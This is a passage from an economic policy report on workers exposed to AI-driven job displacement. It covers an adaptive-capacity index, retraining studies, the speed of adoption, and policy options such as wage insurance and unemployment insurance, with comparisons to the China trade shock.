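- Age is the share of workers who are 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The formula for transferable skills gives more weight to large and growing occupations:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

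Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the skills of occupations i and j, Eⱼ is the number of jobs in occupation j, and gⱼ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. Suppose there were only two occupations besides i. One has 100,000 jobs, will grow by 10 percent and has a similarity of 0.9. The other has 300,000 jobs, will shrink by 10 percent and has a similarity of 0.5. The result is (110,000 × 0.9 + 270,000 × 0.5) / 380,000 = 0.62.

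Manning and Aguirre then convert each component to standard deviations above or below the average, reverse the sign for age, and take the mean of the four. Suppose workers in an occupation are 0.8 below average on savings, 0.4 below on skills and 0.2 above on local jobs, and the share who are older is 1.0 above average. Their mean is (−0.8 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 1.0) / 4 = −0.5. The final score is the occupation's rank, so a score of 20 percent means its average worker has more adaptive capacity than 20 percent of American workers.

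### Six million workers with high exposure and few options

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24% | 469,000 |
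| Information security analysts | 54% | 97% | 179,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

More exposed workers tend to have more adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, compared with about 9.3 million if the two measures were unrelated. Office clerks and the two groups of secretaries in the table account for 5 million of the 6.1 million.

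Savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), compared with 0.43 for local jobs and 0.23 for transferable skills. This makes the overall result less reassuring, because savings help people pay the rent while they look for work, but there is little evidence that they lead to better-paid jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't noticeably raise their next wage. A financial analyst with large savings could therefore score very highly and still take a lasting pay cut.

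### Does the index predict who would lose most?

Manning and Aguirre did not test their index against what happened to displaced workers. They chose the four components because earlier studies had linked each one to the cost of losing a job, but weighted them equally for simplicity. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, argues that the weights should reflect evidence on how much each characteristic helps, and would also like to see a version that includes home equity, since a house is the main form of saving for many families.

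A fairly simple test would be to calculate the scores from 2015 data, follow people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs over the next few years, and check whether those from low-scoring occupations lost more.

Research supports parts of the index. Goldman's finding that young and urban workers lost less after technology displaced them fits the age and local-jobs components. In Sweden, age and population density were among the best predictors of how much displaced workers lost. But Papanikolaou points to American research in which losses from labour-saving technology were not systematically related to age. Even a good index of occupations would miss most of the differences between people. After the German plant closures, for example, workers with identical records often had very different losses.

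Papanikolaou's main objection is that exposure poorly predicts who loses a job. A technology can increase demand for an occupation and still hurt the people already in it. Between 1980 and 2010, technologies that helped with non-routine tasks raised the earnings of newcomers to the affected occupations but slightly lowered the earnings of people already in them. Older and better-paid workers lost the most. So far, AI seems to be having the opposite effect, since experienced workers have kept their jobs while young people have had trouble getting hired. If the older pattern returns, some of the well-paid professionals at the top of the index could be in more danger than their scores suggest.

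### Clerical workers compared with factory workers

The 6.1 million workers are a very different group from the factory workers of 2000. According to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women. Manufacturing, by contrast, employed more men than other industries did.

Education is harder to compare. In 2000, 78 percent of factory workers had no four-year degree. Workers exposed to AI are well educated as a whole. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 17.4 percent of their most exposed group had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group, and that the exposed group earned 47 percent more. But these averages include many programmers and financial analysts, so we can learn little from them about office clerks.

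Limited savings are one reason many clerical workers score badly. The payroll records that researchers used to study factory workers don't include savings, but many of those workers were well paid for their level of education, which would have made it easier to save.

The clearest difference between these workers and the factory workers is where they work. Furniture and clothing factories were clustered in particular towns, but every town has clerks. Manning and Aguirre studied 927 cities and towns, including their surrounding areas. In 90 percent of them, workers with high exposure to AI and low capacity to change jobs made up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of the workforce. The highest share was 6.9 percent. Shares are highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, because universities and government offices employ many clerks.

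Brookings suggests that clerical workers who lose their jobs might therefore still find plenty of work locally. Most towns should then avoid the kind of collapse that follows when the main employer closes. But other local work won't help a secretary who wants another secretarial job if every office in town is cutting those jobs.

### Retraining people from exposed occupations

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied people who trained under WIOA or its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations later earned about $1,470 a quarter more than similar people who had received only help with job search, a gain of about 14 percent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more.

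The researchers paired each trainee with someone who had not trained but had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of the exposure ranking. Among those who qualified, they chose the person most similar in age, sex, race, education, location, receipt of benefits and a few other respects. For example, they might match a 45-year-old office clerk in Ohio who took a bookkeeping course with an Ohio receptionist of about the same age who only got help with applications. The matching produced 108,215 pairs. The two groups had earned about the same before they entered the programme, even though the researchers didn't match on earnings, which makes the comparison more credible.

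The estimated gain still looks too large. It is well above the usual gains in Heinrich and Mueser's review, and in the WIA experiment access to training money added nothing to earnings. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues point out that caseworkers decide who can train, so selection is partly a matter of chance, but caseworkers may also pick the people with the best prospects. The trainees were more likely than their matches to already have some work when they entered the programme. Most of the gain came from the last few years of the data, when employers were short of workers.

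People who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained $1,039 a quarter, 29 percent less than the $1,470 average for all trainees from exposed occupations. "AI-intensive" here means highly exposed to AI, which includes customer service and office clerk jobs, so the result doesn't show that learning to use AI is a bad investment. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that workers from exposed occupations tend to do better if they aim for less exposed jobs.

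Hyman, Lahey and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left them and trained typically moved into work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because even if training made no difference, roughly half of trainees would earn more than the workers they were matched with and roughly half would end up in more exposed occupations, so about a quarter would do both by chance. Among individual trainees, 26 to 28 percent met the definition, or 28 to 34 percent with a measure of exposure designed for language models.

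The main results cover only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, which leaves out anyone who didn't find work. Including them hardly changed the estimated gain. A bigger limitation is that only 22 percent of the training records had complete occupation codes, although people without codes seemed similar in other ways. The trainees had earned about $40,000 a year on average, so the findings are more relevant to office clerks than to lawyers.

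The data also end in 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, so nearly all the trainees were looking for work before employers made much use of generative AI. An office clerk who trained as a medical secretary in 2018 may have got a good raise, but would have moved into an occupation that now has high exposure to AI and low adaptive capacity.

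## Where the comparison between factory workers and AI holds and fails

A machinist who lost a factory job in 2003 could look for work in hospitals, shops and restaurants, which were still hiring. A secretary who lost a job to AI might find many other service employers cutting staff too, but would probably live somewhere with a wider range of employers than a town that depended on furniture factories.

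### Losses spread across the country

In Oakfield, the invented town with 10,000 workers, 750 people would lose their jobs if half the furniture workers did, or 7.5 percent of the workforce. An average American town of that size has about 420 workers with both high exposure to AI and low adaptive capacity. If half of them lost their jobs, the town would lose 2.1 percent of its jobs. Its shops would keep most of their customers, and a long local decline would be much less likely than in Oakfield.

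This is an advantage over the China shock, but it protects towns more than workers. Laid-off furniture workers rarely moved away, most likely because other furniture towns were also in trouble. Secretaries would have the same problem if offices in every city were cutting the same jobs. The losses could also extend far beyond these 420 people, since AI can do many of the tasks of better-placed workers too.

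Some regions would still lose more than others, though it is hard to say which. Brookings quotes a 2019 study that concluded automation could hit less-educated states and counties that specialise in manufacturing and low-end services especially hard. Exposure scores for language models are instead higher for office jobs. People already use AI much more in some parts of the country than in others, but Leibenluft warns that the places that use it most may not be the ones that lose the most jobs. After the China shock, areas with many graduates recovered best because their service industries grew. AI could weaken that advantage if it reduces hiring in professional services.

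### How quickly offices could change

AI's ability to do paid work has improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

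Chinese goods took seven years to go from 2.0 to 7.9 percent of the manufactured goods Americans used. But those percentages measure sales that had already gone to China, while the index measures what AI could do if given the work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on further progress in AI. AT&T, for example, took nearly 60 years to replace its telephone operators.

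The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that focuses on workers' pay, treats AI as one more technological shock until evidence shows otherwise. Unemployment figures so far are consistent with that view, but they are weak evidence about the next ten years because most firms had not yet adopted AI when the figures were collected.

Even if firms adopt AI slowly on average, many of the layoffs could come at once. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Firms may put off reorganising their offices until a recession, and the more AI can do by then, the more jobs they could cut.

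### Why the same losses cost more when they come faster

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a slow and a fast adoption of AI. In both cases AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all work. Adoption starts at 10 percent of its final level and reaches 90 percent after 14.6 years in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast one. In a workforce of 160 million, roughly the size of the American one, about 50 million people lose their jobs in either case, but the peak rate is 4.2 million a year in the slow case and 14 million a year in the fast one.

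Displaced workers need a training place, advice or some other route to a new job, and there is a limit to how many can get through each year:

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

- M is the number of displaced workers who move into new jobs each year.
- U is the number still trying to.
- Z is the most that the system can handle in a year. In the main scenario it is 2.6 percent of the workforce, the same as peak job losses on the slow path.
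- ρ is how quickly people would get through if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati estimates it from WIOA training records as 1.26 a year, which means an average of about nine and a half months.

The table applies this formula to an area with 100,000 workers.

| Displaced workers still looking | Moves into new jobs per year | Average time to get through at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 year |
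| 5,000 | 2,390 | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 3.8 years |

As the wait gets longer, retirement or disability benefits look better. More retrained workers also enter other industries at once, which pushes down pay there and makes waiting even less attractive. Levy Yeyati finds that 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one, or about 4 million and 13 million people in the workforce of 160 million.

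Employers have no reason to consider how their layoffs affect other people in the queue. Each additional worker who loses a job at the peak of the slow path costs those people a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years for a job lost five years later. A firm could therefore gain by automating during the peak even when society would be better off if it waited.

Fast adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the main scenario, fast adoption is worth the extra harm only if AI eventually raises productivity by at least 7.2 percent. That threshold is based on valuing the free time of people who leave work at 58 percent of the pay they could have earned. If only lost output counts, the threshold is 12 percent. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with productivity gains of about 4 and 9 percent, based on OECD estimates.

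The 26 percent figure isn't a forecast, because nobody has measured how many displaced workers the economy can absorb. Far more than 4.2 million Americans lose a job and find another every year, but most of them can look for similar work, which would be much harder if whole occupations were shrinking. The model also has to match a starting figure of 8 percent, from a survey that asked people about their situation only once. Some of those who had left the labour force may have gone back to work later.

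Levy Yeyati also assumes that every job AI takes over displaces a worker. On the slow path, about 1.9 percent of jobs disappear each year while adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent. If a typical career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so employers could make many of the cuts by not replacing them. On the fast path, 6.4 percent of jobs disappear each year, and retirements could cover less than half of the cuts. The model therefore probably overestimates displacement, especially on the slow path, where more of the harm would fall on young people looking for a first job.

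The basic conclusion is still convincing. Canadian workers recovered well from tariff cuts phased in over ten years, and pay fell much more for German workers who lost their jobs in a recession, when many others were also looking for work.

### Which jobs would take people in

After 2000, services added enough jobs to replace those lost in factories, though many paid less. Levy Yeyati assumes that some sectors will again take in displaced workers and that AI won't change how much workers there produce. If 65 of every 100 workers are already in those sectors and another 10 join them, pay there falls by about 9 percent with the values Levy Yeyati uses. It would fall further if AI also reduced demand for labour there.

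Pay could also hold up better than in the model, which leaves out the effect of lower prices on other spending. If AI makes legal advice and insurance cheaper, customers have more money for restaurant meals and home repairs, and those businesses may hire.

Hands-on work such as nursing, elder care and plumbing seems most likely to absorb people who lose office jobs, since language models can do little of it. Clerical workers may find it easier to enter some of these jobs than male factory workers did. Most clerical workers are women, and women held most of the jobs later added in areas hit by Chinese competition.

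But former factory workers got few of those jobs, and former clerks might not do much better. A clerk would need years of training to become a nurse. They could become a care assistant much sooner, but probably at lower pay. AI could also replace some health care jobs, such as those of the many medical secretaries in doctors' offices.

AI will create jobs, as Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* points out, but some of them may not last. China is encouraging people to become data labellers, who prepare examples for AI systems to learn from, or to make videos with AI. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, describes complaints on Chinese social media about low pay, repetitive work and training certificates that employers don't value. These complaints are weak evidence about pay, but young people in China are right to ask whether further automation will remove these jobs too.

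The number of good jobs that remain may depend partly on which technologies companies choose to build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Software that helped a nurse diagnose common illnesses would qualify, because a clinic could then use nurses for more of its work, but software that only replaced the receptionist would not.

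Anthropic (2026) warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour. Displaced factory workers could turn to other sectors, even if those paid less, so their experience would be a poor guide if AI could do almost everything more cheaply than people.

### Training for a job that may disappear

A course has to raise pay for long enough to cover its cost. Suppose it costs C, including lost wages, and raises pay by g a year. Each year after the first, there is a chance h that AI wipes out the gain for good. If future gains are discounted at a rate r, and retirement is a long way off, the expected value of the higher pay is g / (r + h). The course is therefore worthwhile only if:

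h < g / C − r

The table uses the costs and gains from earlier examples, with a discount rate of 4 percent.

| Course | Cost | Gain per year | Highest risk at which it pays | How long the gain must last on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of full-time study | $27,500 | $2,700 | 6% a year | 17 years |
| 15 weeks, with the average WorkAdvance gain | $10,300 | $1,965 | 15% a year | 7 years |
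| 15 weeks, with the Per Scholas gain | $10,300 | $4,877 | 43% a year | 2 years |

Short courses are safer when nobody knows which skills will keep their value. But Per Scholas trains people for IT, where AI can already do many of the tasks, so new trainees may gain less than those in the trial did. Long courses can still make sense if they lead to work that is hard to automate. Injured Danish builders, for example, took degrees that used what they already knew about construction.

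Some TAA trainees prepared for jobs in industries that were already shrinking. Choosing a course is harder today, because demand for a skill may fall sharply while someone is still training.

### Help for everyone who loses a job

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), officials had to establish that foreign competition had caused each group's job losses, and the program reached only a minority of the workers who needed it. Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be harder. If an insurance company adopts AI, loses customers and then lays off 100 clerks, it may be impossible to tell how many would have kept their jobs without the AI.

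Leibenluft therefore recommends making most help available to all displaced workers, whatever the reason for the job loss. Leibenluft also argues that it would be perverse to give much more help to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. Any extra support for people hurt by AI should be added to this general help, with simple rules and a deadline for decisions. For example, everyone who loses a job in certain high-risk occupations could qualify automatically.

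The help also has to grow when job losses do. In 1974, Congress created a trust fund for TAA that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into practice. Leibenluft suggests that a similar fund for AI could be financed by taxing those who profit most from the technology.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for expanding unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and responds to job losses of every kind. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* questions whether the system could support millions of people. More generous benefits would give displaced workers time to look for a suitable job, but they wouldn't make up the lost pay of someone who takes a lower-paying one.

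Unemployment insurance, TAA and wage insurance also do nothing for a graduate who has never had a job. This is a serious gap, because the clearest sign of AI in the employment data so far is that firms hire fewer young people in exposed occupations.

Creating jobs could help this group. Sperling (2026) argues in *On AI* that the goal should be full employment rather than cash payments that compensate people for having no work. An opinion piece in The American Prospect proposes taxing AI to fund new jobs and adjusting the rate so that jobs appear as fast as AI eliminates them. Setting that rate would be difficult because researchers disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated so far. A simpler rule would be to spend more on new jobs whenever unemployment rises.

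Unions could also help workers before and after a layoff. In Germany, robots cut factory employment by less where more workers belonged to unions. In the 1960s, an automation fund set up through collective bargaining at the American meatpacker Armour helped workers retrain or relocate. Leibenluft reports that its leaders improved the help after early difficulties. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining nationwide. This might make the help easier to use, but few American workers now belong to a union, so most unions would have to build much of the system from scratch.

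Solon and Gramm, in an article on the Hudson Institute's website, object that earlier programmes did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. The Mathematica evaluation of TAA supports their objection, but the trials of sector-based training and the later study of wage insurance do not. The objection is therefore a better reason to be selective about which programmes to expand than to do nothing.

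Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues for helping workers now despite uncertainty about AI. Levy Yeyati's model gives one reason to prepare early. With twice the capacity to move people into new jobs, an extra displaced worker at the peak costs others 0.31 years of earnings instead of 1.29, and fast adoption is worthwhile if it raises productivity by as little as 3.4 percent. But the model counts only people who reach new jobs, so paying for 100,000 more training places would achieve little if the courses taught the wrong skills or employers weren't hiring.

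### Wage insurance for office workers

Wage insurance has a big advantage over retraining because nobody has to predict which skills will be valuable in ten years. TAA's old rules for it would suit many older clerical workers. A clerk of 55 whose pay fell from $42,000 to $34,000 would get half the gap for two years, or $8,000 in total. A programmer of the same age who went from $130,000 to $80,000 would get nothing, because the new job paid more than the $50,000 limit.

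Congress could raise that limit, but much of the extra money would go to people who were still well paid. At the old average payment of $5,600, paying a million recipients would cost $5.6 billion, before any savings on other benefits.

Leibenluft thinks wage insurance makes the most sense for older workers. *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would offer wage insurance, retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers of any age whom AI displaces. If AI left large numbers of people permanently without work, the plan would put more emphasis on guaranteeing an income than on getting people back into jobs. Litan makes a similar proposal, with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

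A subsidy for taking a lower-paid job helps only if such jobs exist. If a million clerks were applying for the same kinds of work, the subsidy would still replace some lost pay for those who found jobs, but it might raise employment much less than it did under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

### Slowing AI down to protect jobs

In guidelines issued on 23 October 2026, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how far and how fast AI spreads in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson says no body this senior had made such a clear request for slower adoption before, but adds that the government still strongly supports the spread of AI and mainly wants more time for retraining. In the same guidelines, the State Council asked schools and universities to expand AI courses very quickly.

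Chinese firms may not want to wait, because demand is weak, profit margins are thin and many are looking for ways to cut costs. Economists doubt that the government has enough money for widespread retraining, and one warns that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years. Proposed "skills accounts" would split the cost of retraining between the state, employers and workers.

Slower adoption of AI can help workers even if nobody uses the extra time to build training centres, because more of them retire before their jobs disappear and fewer look for work at once. But everyone else waits longer for the benefits of AI, and a country that slows down alone may lose orders to foreign competitors, which could also put people out of work.

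Canada's trade agreement with the United States set a timetable for its tariff cuts, so firms could plan for them. The passage Farquharson quotes gives no timetable, so a worker in a labour-intensive industry can't tell from it whether to look for another job this year or in five years.
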